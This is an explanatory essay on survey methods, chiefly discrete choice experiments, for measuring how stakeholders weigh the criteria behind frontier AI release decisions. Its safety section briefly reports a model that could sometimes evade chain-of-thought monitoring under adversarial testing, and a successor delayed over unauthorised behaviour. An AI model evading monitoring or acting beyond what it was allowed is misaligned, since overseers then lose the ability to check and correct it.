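# Eliciting stakeholder preferences over the release of frontier AI models

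## Release decisions and why their criteria need weights

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A release decision is the choice to withhold such a model, delay it, give limited access, offer it generally, or publish its parameters. Developers make most of these decisions today, and governments want a larger part in them. The criteria for these decisions conflict. A more capable model helps more people but can also do more damage, and longer testing finds more faults but delays access to a useful tool. Preference elicitation is a family of survey methods for measuring how much weight a person gives each criterion, usually by asking them to choose between described options. Economists and market researchers developed these methods for other purposes, and there is still little direct evidence on AI releases.

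### The range of options

The release options differ in who can use the model and in how much the developer can take back afterwards.

Withholding keeps the model inside the company, where staff may still use it for research and programming. This leaves some risk, as Anthropic told reporters, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Delay is withholding with an intention to release later, normally once a test is complete or a safeguard works. Under limited access, the developer picks or vets the users, so it knows who they are and can cut them off. Limited access can have tiers. In August 2026, OpenAI announced two for approved security specialists in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). General access lets anyone who signs up or pays use the model through an app or a programming interface. The model stays on servers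 the developer controls, and the developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the service.

In an open-weight release, the developer gives up that control by publishing the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run and alter the model. Independent researchers can examine it, and users no longer depend on one company. But users can also remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

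### Four decisions from 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic was worried enough about a model, Claude Mythos Preview, to hold a 24-hour internal review before staff could use an early version widely, which it had never done before. Its testers then found that the model could discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In the model's system card, which reports the developer's tests, Anthropic explains that it gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work because the same skill serves both defenders and attackers. It announced this on 7 April. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, says the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Dataconomy (2026) put the number of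 partner organisations at around 50, and contrasted this with OpenAI's plan to distribute its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more broadly among vetted users.

OpenAI faced a similar problem in the summer. In *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, the company announced that its next model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. Two days later it released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with access for paying users and software developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The strongest cyber features went to a small group of testers. OpenAI admitted that its extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including the work of people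 defending their own systems.

On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Exame.

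The most recent case is broader. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. The pause does not cover everything Anthropic sells, and the company had updated its top models, Mythos and Fable, earlier in November. Still, the trend toward limiting public release is fairly clear. A week before Amodei's statement, Exame relayed an Axios report in which employees of both companies said some of their coming models might never reach the public.

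None of these four decisions involved publishing a model's parameters. Each depended on a company's internal comparison of the model's possible benefits and harms to people.

### Criteria without a rate of exchange

Both companies have a safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will require. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A model meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. This threshold is reasonably exact, but OpenAI's assessments of risk and benefit are much less so. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe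 harm, but put no figure on the remaining risk. It described the benefit even more vaguely. In an August statement on the same model, it wrote that such systems should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, and that it wanted to deploy them responsibly and broadly. It is hard to disagree with these statements, but they give little help in choosing a release date.

Anthropic describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a way to ensure that its models' benefits exceed their downsides. It assessed Mythos Preview qualitatively, judging the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and expecting the risk from novel ones to stay low, with substantial uncertainty, even after a general release. Its decision against general availability was the most restrictive release decision of the spring, but Anthropic says in a footnote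 that this did not stem from the policy's requirements. Instead, it weighed defensive use against offensive use, and published the outcome without saying how much of one it would have traded for the other.

The same problem arises when the criteria all concern safety. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the launch of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model resisted jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) better than its predecessor. It also drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. However, the model was harder to monitor by reading its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade such monitoring under adversarial testing. Somebody at OpenAI decided that the gains outweighed the loss. There is no common unit for checking that judgement, and a reader who cares more about monitoring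 could reasonably disagree.

A preference weight, which is how much a criterion counts in a person's choices, would supply such a unit. A developer can also try to do without weights by ruling out any model that exceeds a fixed level of risk, whatever its benefits, but someone must then choose that level.

### Forecasts and preferences

People may disagree about a release because they expect different outcomes or because they differ on what matters. Surveys are suited only to the second kind of disagreement.

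Let $p$ be the probability that immediate release leads to some serious harm which waiting would prevent. Let $H$ be how bad a person holds that harm to be, and $B$ how good the same person holds the benefits of not waiting to be, in the same units. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability favours release when

$$B > pH, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p < \frac{B}{H}.$$

The left side of the second inequality is a forecast, and the right side is a preference, namely the highest probability of harm that this person would accept in return for the benefit. A person whose ratio $B/H$ is 0.02 favours release if she puts the probability of harm at 1%, and opposes it at 4%. Her colleague, with a ratio of 0.005, opposes release even at 1%. (The numbers are invented, and real people do not always treat probabilities this evenly.) If both vote to wait, we cannot tell from the votes alone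 whether each vote reflects a pessimistic forecast or a strong aversion to harm. Better evidence about the model might change her vote but not his.

Risk managers already separate risk analysis, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of a harm, from risk evaluation, which compares the result with criteria set beforehand and decides whether it is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows this division and notes that two international standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. The paper gives priority to the second definition, which makes sense for its purpose. However, that definition leaves out benefits, so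 the release decision has to account for them separately.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They want decision-makers to show that they understand the safety justification (the claims, argument and evidence that a system is safe to deploy) and, separately, that they understand the decision itself and the frame in which it arises. Evidence about preferences would belong with the decision and its frame, and could not make up for a weak safety justification.

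Public argument tends to mix forecasts with preferences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices can make AI's risks very small, though never zero. Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, arguing that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is far shorter than that. This part of their disagreement is about forecasts. Both men want the risk to be very small, and a survey that measured only how much they dislike catastrophe might find no difference between them. A researcher who wants to measure preferences therefore has to state the probabilities in the question, and leave it to other work to find out whether they are right.

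### Whose preferences, and from what evidence

The public, regulators and developers each have a claim to be heard. The public, including people who never use these models, receives most of the benefits and bears most of the harm, but has no part in companies' release decisions. A legislature or agency might want to know the public's preferences to make its rules more legitimate, or to learn whether a proposed rule would sacrifice more benefits for safety than people want. Regulators, here the officials who write or apply rules on AI, including the staff of government testing bodies, have to turn phrases such as "acceptable risk" into decisions on particular models. Their preferences would show how they are likely to use their discretion, and whether two officials would use it alike. That may soon matter more, since Amodei has called for mandatory testing and for a brake on the deployment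 of models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Developers, here the people who build the models and the executives who approve their release, currently make the release decisions. They know the systems best and have the most money at stake, so an outside body would want to see where their preferences differ from everyone else's.

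Developers' actions give some evidence of their preferences. Economists call preferences inferred from choices with real consequences revealed preferences, and those inferred from survey answers stated preferences. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to act on its mission. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes an October post in which he said that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. If so, the company valued what it gained by waiting at least as highly as that part of its lead. A single choice gives only a lower bound of this kind, and only for all the company's reasons combined, including safety, reputation and relations with government.

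It is also unclear how much the company gave up by postponing its next training run. According to the commentary, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so nobody outside can confirm the postponement. The commentary does accept that there was some delay, because the company had disclosed one in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in an industry where American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes the rise harder to interpret, but it hardly suggests that investors saw the delay as a sacrifice.

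The difficulty is worse for the other two groups. Members of the public have never made a release decision and regulators have made few, so their stated preferences are almost the only evidence of how they weigh the criteria.

The simplest instrument is the opinion poll, in which people say whether they support a policy or which of two policies they prefer. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), for example, reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in the United States, in which support for federal oversight of advanced AI ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The questions differed in policy as well as wording, so phrasing alone does not explain the spread. A pair of questions on local data centres gives a cleaner comparison, and it shows that support depended on the alternative offered. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents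 preferred a ban, but support for the identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. The institute notes that researchers have rarely measured the public's preferences against the trade-offs involved, and the percentage in favour of a policy does not measure how much delay or lost benefit its supporters would accept.

Other methods are meant to measure that quantity. Suppose a rule required every frontier model to pass three months of independent testing before general release.

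- In contingent valuation, the researcher describes the rule and asks directly for a willingness to pay, for instance whether the respondent would accept a subscription that costs five dollars more a month. The answer puts a price on the rule as a whole and does not divide it among the rule's parts.
- Conjoint analysis breaks the option up. The researcher describes each hypothetical release, or profile, by several attributes (length of testing, who gets access, chance of a serious incident) and varies the level of each. In rating-based conjoint, respondents score one profile at a time, and the analyst works out from the scores how much each level adds or subtracts.
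- In choice-based conjoint, respondents see two or more profiles together and pick one, which forces them to give something up.
- A discrete choice experiment (DCE) can look identical to the respondent. The difference lies in the analysis: the researcher designs the series of choices in order to estimate an explicit model of how choices arise from utility, the overall value a person places on an option.

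Many researchers loosely treat the last two names as synonyms. The model is useful here because the analyst can divide one estimated coefficient by another to estimate, for example, how many weeks of delay a person would accept to lower the chance of a serious incident by one percentage point.

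## Turning a release decision into choice tasks

*Stated Choice Experiments* (2021) divides each question in a discrete choice experiment, called a choice task, into four elements: the scenario that gives the context, the alternatives, the profile of each alternative, and the way respondents answer. A mistake in any of them can distort the preference weights, and better statistical analysis usually won't correct the distortion.

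Health economists have detailed guidance on such studies because they often ask patients to weigh the benefit of a treatment against a small chance of serious harm. Task forces of the International Society for Pharmacoeconomics and Outcomes Research (ISPOR) have published three reports. The first, *Conjoint analysis applications in health* (Bridges, Hauber and Marshall, 2011), sets out a ten-item checklist covering everything from the research question to the presentation of the study. The second, *Constructing Experimental Designs for Discrete-Choice Experiments* (Johnson, Lancsar and Marshall, 2013), compares ways of choosing which profiles to show. The third, *Statistical Methods for the Analysis of Discrete Choice Experiments* (2016), covers the analysis. The first two explicitly endorse no particular method, so researchers still have to choose their own and justify the choice.

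### Criteria and levels

The first list of criteria should be long. Safety frameworks and system cards supply many candidates, such as the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, the model's resistance to jailbreaks and how easily staff can monitor its reasoning. The release decisions of 2026 add others, including who gets access and how long defenders have to prepare. But developers wrote the frameworks and system cards, so a list drawn only from those documents could miss what matters to other stakeholders. Interviews with regulators and members of the public might add effects on jobs, or who pays when something goes wrong.

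A language model can also suggest criteria. Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, presents an open-source survey platform that does this, but argues that researchers must ground the attributes in theory and knowledge of the field. The platform generates its text with an OpenAI model, which would be an awkward source of criteria for judging OpenAI's releases.

The list then has to be cut to a handful of criteria. In *Sample Size Requirements for Discrete-Choice Experiments in Healthcare*, de Bekker-Grob, Donkers and colleagues (2015) reviewed 69 health studies published in 2012 and found that four to six attributes and 9 to 16 tasks per respondent were common. Brauner's platform allows at most six attributes, since beyond that people tire quickly and the study needs many more respondents. Some criteria are easy to drop because they matter mainly as a means to another. Resistance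 to jailbreaks, for example, matters largely because it lowers the chance of an attack. Others can be dropped because they hardly differ between realistic releases or take too long to explain.

A medical study gives an idea of which kinds of attributes to keep. Lewandowska, Street and colleagues, in *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment*, asked 533 Australians to compare AI systems that differed in accuracy, decision-making autonomy, out-of-pocket cost, treatment timelines and data privacy. The list included benefits, a price and safeguards, so respondents had to trade them off against each other.

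The analyst then chooses levels for each attribute. Their range has to be wide enough to change some people's choices, but experts should still find every level possible. If delay varied only between zero and two weeks, most respondents would ignore it, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that people do not care about delay. A numerical attribute also needs at least three levels if the analyst wants to check, for example, whether a second six months of delay matters as much as the first.

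Suppose a government agency wants to know how the public weighs the criteria for releasing a new frontier model. It chooses five attributes. The study is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of any real model's risks or benefits.

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Chance that the model enables a severe attack within a year of release | 1, 5 or 10 in 1,000 |
| Delay before release | 0, 6 or 12 months |
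| Safety testing | developer only, or independent |
| Access | general, or vetted organisations only |
| Working time saved | 1, 3 or 5 hours per office worker each week |

One task might offer two releases, both with general access. Release A has a 5 in 1,000 chance of an attack, no delay, testing by the developer only and five hours saved a week. Release B has a 1 in 1,000 chance, a 12-month delay, independent testing and three hours saved a week. Someone who picks B accepts a year's wait and two fewer hours saved a week in return for a lower risk and independent testing. The researcher cannot tell from this answer alone whether the person cared about the risk, the testing or both, and so needs more tasks that combine the levels differently.

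### From 108 profiles to eight questions

The five attributes give a full factorial design of $3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 108$ profiles, which can be paired in $108 \times 107 / 2 = 5{,}778$ ways. No respondent can answer that many questions, and many are not worth asking. In 1,188 of the pairs, about a fifth, access is the same and one release is at least as good on every other attribute, assuming the respondent prefers independent testing, more time saved, less risk and less delay. Choosing between these releases involves no sacrifice, so it reveals little about how people trade one criterion against another.

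A fractional design uses a selection of the profiles. The traditional aim is orthogonality, which means that each level of an attribute appears equally often with each level of every other attribute. If independent testing mostly appeared alongside low risk, the analyst could not easily tell which of the two attracted people. A simple way to build an orthogonal selection for the example is to number the three levels of risk, delay and time saved as 0, 1 and 2, keep only the combinations whose numbers add up to a multiple of three, and pair each of these with every combination of testing and access. This leaves 36 profiles. Every pair of attributes is still balanced, but if people mind risk more when there is no delay, the analyst may mistake part of that interaction for an effect of time saved.

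Exact orthogonality restricts the number of profiles, and it may be impossible once the researcher rules out absurd combinations. Computer programs therefore search for designs that come close, and often score them by D-efficiency. Sawtooth Software's *Technical Notes about the CVA Designer* and Quality America's *Determinant efficiency* both define it through a determinant:

$$D\text{-efficiency} = \frac{\left|X^{\top}X\right|^{1/p}}{N}$$

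$X$ is a table with one row for each of the $N$ profiles and one column for each of the $p$ coefficients. With suitable coding, a balanced and orthogonal design scores 1. For example, a design might have eight profiles that vary only testing and access, with levels coded as −1 and +1. If each of the four combinations appears twice, $X^{\top}X$ has 8 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so its determinant is 64 and the score is $\sqrt{64}/8 = 1$. Suppose instead that independent testing appears with vetted access three times, developer-only testing appears with general access three times, and the other two combinations appear once each. The off-diagonal entries rise to 4, the determinant falls to 48, and the score drops to about 0.87.

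This formula suits studies in which people rate profiles one at a time. When people choose between profiles, precision also depends on their preferences, because the analyst learns very little from a question that everyone answers the same way. Designers of choice tasks therefore guess the coefficients and use them to calculate the covariance matrix $\Omega$, which shows how uncertain the $K$ estimates would be. They then try to minimise the D-error, $|\Omega|^{1/K}$. In a worked example with three coefficients, Choice Modelling Academy's *Efficient designs* (2025) obtains a D-error of 0.3029. The software starts with an initial design, swaps levels within an attribute, recalculates the D-error, and repeats.

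The number of tasks needed depends on the number of coefficients. The example has eight coefficients if the analyst estimates a separate effect for every level except each attribute's baseline (two each for risk, delay and time saved, and one each for testing and access). A choice between two releases gives one comparison, so the minimum is eight different tasks. Choice Modelling Academy's *A guide to experimental design* (2025) recommends three times the minimum, or 24. The agency could split these into three questionnaires of eight tasks and randomly assign each respondent to one.

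Political scientists usually have a computer draw every level at random for every profile. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025), the protocol for a British survey about software that helps social workers screen referrals, uses this approach. Each participant makes six choices, each between two randomly generated tools. The order of the attributes varies at random between participants but stays the same for each one. Full randomisation requires no guess about preferences and makes the attributes orthogonal on average. It also suits the average marginal component effect, the measure most political scientists report. This is a level's effect on the chance that a profile is chosen, averaged over the other attributes. However, in the release example, the two profiles would have the same kind of testing half the time, and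 the analyst would learn nothing about preferences over testing from those tasks.

The choice of design may matter less than the technical literature suggests. *Experimental design issues in choice-based conjoint applied to patient choice in healthcare* describes a randomised trial in which Kinter and colleagues gave patients with schizophrenia either an orthogonal or a D-efficient design. An overall test found no difference in coefficients between the designs, but this was only one trial, and the designs could still differ in precision. In *Sample size selection for discrete choice experiments using design features*, Assele, Meulders and Vandebroek cite work by Rose and Bliemer in which efficient designs were better than orthogonal ones at detecting significant effects, provided the initial guesses were reliable. Full randomisation seems a good default for a public survey with a thousand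 or more respondents, while an efficient design is more useful when respondents are scarce.

### Attributes that cause one another

None of these designs can prevent respondents from inferring more from a profile than it states. An analyst who compares answers across profiles assumes information equivalence, which means that changing an attribute's level does not change respondents' beliefs about anything the attribute is not meant to describe.

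In a release decision, respondents can easily fail to judge each attribute separately, because the attributes affect one another. Independent testers may find faults that the developer missed, and fixing those faults lowers the risk. Suppose two profiles both show a 5 in 1,000 chance of an attack, but only one had independent testing. A respondent who distrusts the developer may read the figure in the other profile as 10 in 1,000. The coefficient for testing then includes part of her aversion to attacks. If the agency later uses the results to assess a testing requirement, it will add the value people place on testing to the value of the risk reduction that testing brings, and count part of the benefit twice.

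The agency can reduce this problem by explaining, before the first task, that the figure is the risk remaining after all testing and repairs, and that the same expert panel estimated it for every release. The testing coefficient should then reflect what people value about independent testing apart from lower risk, such as accountability. The agency could also omit the risk attribute from a random half of the questionnaires. If respondents in that half would give up many more hours of saved time for independent testing than the other half would, much of the appeal of testing comes from the risk reduction they infer from it.

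Testing also takes time, so independent testing with no delay looks odd. The agency could ban the combination, which would remove 18 profiles and leave 90. But independent testing would then appear only with a delay of six months or more, making the effects of testing and delay harder to separate. It may be better to tell respondents that testers receive the model well before the planned release date and that the delay counts from the planned release date.

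Bogiatzis-Gibbons faced a similar problem, because two of his attributes may be correlated in real software: the number of at-risk children a tool prevents from being missed and the number of safe children it spares from needless investigation. He considered building a correlation into the profiles but had no data on its size, so he gave every level the same probability. This is reasonable for fictional tools whose combinations of attributes do not look absurd. A researcher studying AI releases has less justification for ignoring the correlation, since the direction of the link between testing and risk is fairly clear.

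Respondents also guess at what the profile leaves out. A 12-month delay may suggest to them that the company found something alarming, or that a foreign rival will get ahead. Five hours saved each week may suggest a more powerful model, and therefore job losses. Respondents who guess differently are answering different questions, and their answers mix forecasts with preferences, which stating a probability was supposed to prevent.

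The obvious remedy is to state the facts people would otherwise guess. The scenario could explain, for example, that the delay comes from a rule that binds every company, including foreign ones. This makes the question clearer but also narrower, because the resulting weights apply only if rivals wait too. If the agency doubts that they will, it should make the rivals' behaviour an attribute, or test two versions of the scenario.

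The definition of time saved also has to account for access. If "hours per office worker" covers only workers whose employers have the model, restricting access also reduces the total benefit. Averaging across all office workers keeps the total fixed, but makes five hours under restricted access hard to believe. The example uses this average because a less believable profile seems a smaller problem than an attribute whose meaning depends on another attribute.

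The format can also add unintended information. Most studies show profiles in tables, which Brauner notes may lead people to consider attributes separately or ignore some of them. His platform can instead use generative AI to turn each profile into a short story or a picture. A story may hold attention better, but the generating model could describe a cautious laboratory in one profile and a hurried one in another, even though no attribute mentions caution or haste. The platform archives the prompts and generated material, so other researchers can at least look for such differences.

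### Vague words and small chances

"Safe", "low risk" and "thoroughly tested" are poor attribute levels because each respondent interprets them in her own way. If one person takes "low risk" to mean one in a million and another one in a hundred, analysts cannot compare their coefficients, and decision-makers cannot apply them to a model with a measured risk.

Some evidence suggests that vague wording also changes the ranking of attributes. Bogiatzis-Gibbons compares earlier studies of AI in medical diagnosis. Van der Veer and colleagues found that accuracy had the largest effect on choices, while Ploug and colleagues found that human involvement and explainability mattered more. The second study described accuracy only in general terms, such as "somewhat better" than a physician, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests that this may have made accuracy seem less important. The studies also differed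 in other ways, so this is suggestive at best. Bogiatzis-Gibbons uses counts in his own protocol, telling participants that social workers alone miss 10 at-risk children in every 100 referred and that the tools reduce this number by 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

Even the way the release example describes testing is too loose for a real questionnaire. "Independent" could mean a government institute or a firm that the developer pays, and respondents may trust the two very differently. "Severe attack" is also too vague, so the scenario should define it by a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage and use the same threshold in every task.

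Probabilities should share a common denominator. The three chances in the example could be written as 1 in 1,000, 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, but a hurried reader could easily take the largest number for the largest risk. Writing them as 1, 5 and 10 in 1,000 avoids this. A grid of 1,000 small squares, with 1, 5 or 10 coloured, shows both the number of bad outcomes and the much larger number of good ones. The researcher should avoid phrases such as "ten times safer", which are accurate for a drop from 10 to 1 in 1,000 but don't show that the difference is 0.9 percentage points.

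In medicine it is natural to say that 5 of every 1,000 patients suffer a side effect, but an AI release happens only once. The questionnaire could instead ask people to imagine 1,000 situations just like this one, in 5 of which the model enables a severe attack that would not otherwise have happened. Without the words "that would not otherwise have happened", some respondents will include attacks that would occur anyway.

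Much smaller chances are harder to show, since the grid would need 100,000 squares for a chance of 1 in 100,000. A comparison with a familiar danger such as lightning gives a sense of size, but people may tolerate a natural danger more readily than one a company creates. The task could also state the risk over a longer period. A yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is roughly 1 in 1,000 over a century, but few people have clear preferences about a century of AI releases. A good display helps people read the number correctly, but they may still react too little to the size of the risk.

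### An option to release neither

If respondents must choose between A and B, the analyst learns which they prefer but not whether they accept either. Suppose a man opposes any release with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe attack. If he must choose between releases with chances of 5 and 10 in 1,000, he picks the first, and the data record him as choosing a release he opposes. This matters more for AI models than for many consumer products because withholding a model is a real option. Bogiatzis-Gibbons uses forced choices, so his main task cannot show how many people would reject every predictive tool. *A reporting checklist for discrete choice experiments in health* recommends that researchers report whether they forced a choice or offered an opt-out, which lets respondents take none of the profiles.

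Including an opt-out can also change the estimates. *Ranking of meal preferences and interactions with demographic characteristics*, a study of 92 young Australian adults, reports results with and without the opt-out. The coefficient for adequate rather than low nutrition was 0.77 with the opt-out and 0.63 without it, while the coefficient for a price of ten dollars rather than five was nearly the same, at −0.17 with it and −0.16 without it. With so few people, the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the study does not establish that the opt-out changed how people traded price against nutrition.

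Some people will use the opt-out to avoid a difficult comparison, and the analyst then won't learn how they rank the two releases. *Stated Choice Experiments* describes a two-step question that solves much of this problem. In the example, respondents would first choose between A, B and neither. Those who choose neither would then say which release they would prefer if one had to go ahead. The first answer shows whether a release is acceptable, and the two answers together give a ranking of A and B in every task.

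"Release neither" also needs a description, since it has no profile of its own. Some respondents may assume the company destroys the model, and others that it releases the model the following year. The questionnaire could specify that the company keeps the model for internal use and that the public continues to use the models already available. This still leaves a small risk, which the scenario should mention.

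### Piloting and sample size

The first pilot can be a dozen interviews in which people think aloud as they answer. The interviewer asks them to explain the risk figure in their own words and to say why they think a release was delayed. If several people give the same unprompted reason, the scenario has to address it. In a second pilot, respondents complete the actual tasks. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues suggest that 20 to 40 respondents may be enough for rough estimates of the coefficients, which the researcher can use to improve the design and calculate the sample size.

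The pilot can also test attention checks. *Medical Brain Drain*, a study of Italian medical students' job preferences, included a job offer that was worse in every respect and dropped the five students who chose it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons repeats the first task at the end with the two profiles swapped, to see whether people answer consistently. If a release study includes an inferior option, that option should be worse only in its risk and the time it saves, because someone who chooses a longer delay may sincerely want AI to slow down.

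For the main survey, many researchers use a rule of thumb that Orme (2019) explains in *Sample Size Issues for Conjoint Analysis* and attributes to Johnson, the author of Sawtooth Software's program for choice-based conjoint:

$$\frac{nta}{c} \geq 500, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \geq \frac{500c}{ta}$$

Here $n$ is the number of respondents, $t$ the number of tasks each respondent answers, $a$ the number of alternatives per task, excluding "neither", and $c$ the largest number of levels of any attribute. The release example has $c = 3$, $t = 8$ and $a = 2$, so $n \geq 1500/16 = 93.75$, which rounds up to 94 respondents. They would see 1,504 profiles in total, and each level of a three-level attribute would appear about 500 times.

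This is only a minimum. Orme worries that people use the rule to justify samples that are too small, and prefers at least 1,000 appearances per level, which doubles the requirement to 188. For studies that do not compare subgroups, he recommends at least 300 respondents. *Differentiated Care Preferences of Stable Patients on Antiretroviral Therapy in Zambia* followed similar advice, aiming to recruit between 300 and 500 patients when the rule required 107.

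The deeper problem is that the rule ignores the size of the effect. De Bekker-Grob and colleagues give a formula that includes it:

$$N > \left(\frac{(z_{1-\beta} + z_{1-\alpha})\sqrt{\Sigma_k}}{\delta}\right)^2$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the size of the coefficient the researcher wants to detect, and $\Sigma_k$ is the variance of its estimate with a single respondent, which depends on the design and on the preferences the researcher expects. The two $z$ values reflect the accepted risks of false alarms and missed effects, and are 1.64 and 0.84 for a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect). Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many respondents.

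The authors apply the formula to a study of osteoporosis drugs with 16 tasks, two treatments per task and at most four levels. Three respondents would have been enough to detect the dislike of nausea, but 190 were needed to detect the difference between an injection every four months and a monthly tablet. The rule of thumb gives 63 for the same design. In *Delivery preferences for psychological intervention in cardiac rehabilitation*, estimates of the required sample size based on a pilot ranged from 2 respondents for one coefficient to 126,596 for another. The largest figure is so high because the pilot found almost no effect of a printed leaflet.

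Moving a three-level attribute from one level to another might shift the choice between two otherwise identical releases from 50–50 to 55–45. In the release example, detecting a shift of that size would take about 232 respondents. With 94, the survey could reliably detect only a shift to about 58–42 or larger. These figures assume full randomisation, a simple choice model and choices that are otherwise close to even. The table compares them with the rules of thumb, including Assele and colleagues' alternative of 150 answered tasks per coefficient.

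| Basis for the sample size | Respondents needed |
|---|---|
| 500 appearances per level | 94 |
| 150 answered tasks per coefficient | 150 |
| 1,000 appearances per level | 188 |
| Power calculation, shift to 55–45 | 232 |
| 500 appearances of every combination of two attributes' levels ($c = 9$) | 282 |
| Power calculation, shift to 52.5–47.5 | 928 |

The figures from the power calculation are optimistic, because strong preferences on the other attributes make each answer less informative. Assele and colleagues tested several rules and regression methods on 5,199 simulated designs. Depending on the method, between 20% and 40% of the designs had less than 80% power. All the methods did badly when the smallest coefficient was below 0.2, which is too small to move an even split to 55–45.

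In practice, the budget often limits the sample size. Bogiatzis-Gibbons had £6,000, which paid for 2,211 participants for ten minutes each. He estimates that his survey can detect a change of 3 percentage points in the chance that people choose a tool, or 3.9 points after allowing for inconsistent answers. He estimates that detecting a 2-point change would take 4,904 people.

Comparing groups requires even more respondents. Orme recommends at least 200 per group, so a study of the public, regulators and developers would need at least 600. There may not be 200 regulators with relevant experience, in which case the study would need a design suited to small groups of experts. A larger sample also reduces only random error. It doesn't correct the bias that arises if the people who agree to take a survey about AI are unusually worried or enthusiastic about it.

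## The random-utility model and its assumptions

The survey records people's choices between pairs of releases. To estimate preference weights from these choices, the analyst needs a theory of how people choose. Discrete choice experiments use the random utility model, which assumes that a person picks the option with the highest utility. The analyst can observe only part of that utility and treats the rest as random.

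### Origins of the model

The random part came from psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that a person who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions does not always prefer the same one. He supposed that each sample makes an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person prefers whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. The frequency of each answer then measures how far apart the typical values are. If all impressions vary independently and by the same amount, along a normal curve, the distance is

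$$S_1 - S_2 = \sqrt{2}\,z$$

where $z$ is the point on the standard normal curve that matches the share of answers in favour of sample 1. A sample that wins 76% of the comparisons has a $z$ of about 0.71 and lies one unit above its rival, the unit being the standard deviation of a single impression.

Thurstone expected the method to work for opinions on disputed public issues. He also extended it from one judge who compares a pair many times to many judges who each compare it once. He thought this was safe unless the group was split by prejudices for or against particular elements of the items being compared. In a survey about AI releases, prejudices about particular companies or about AI itself could easily split respondents in this way.

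In 1959 R. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, started instead from a rule about odds. If people pick B three times as often as A when only those two are on offer, the ratio stays at three to one whatever other options are added. Heckman (2023) shows in *Probabilistic Choice Models* that if every option also has some chance of being picked, and each option's appeal can be scored without reference to the others, an option's probability is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

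The reason for describing options by their attributes comes from economics. *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (Lancaster, 1976; first published in 1966) assumes that people have preferences over the characteristics of goods rather than the goods themselves. Under this assumption, an analyst can predict the appeal of a release that no respondent has seen, as long as respondents have seen its attributes in other profiles.

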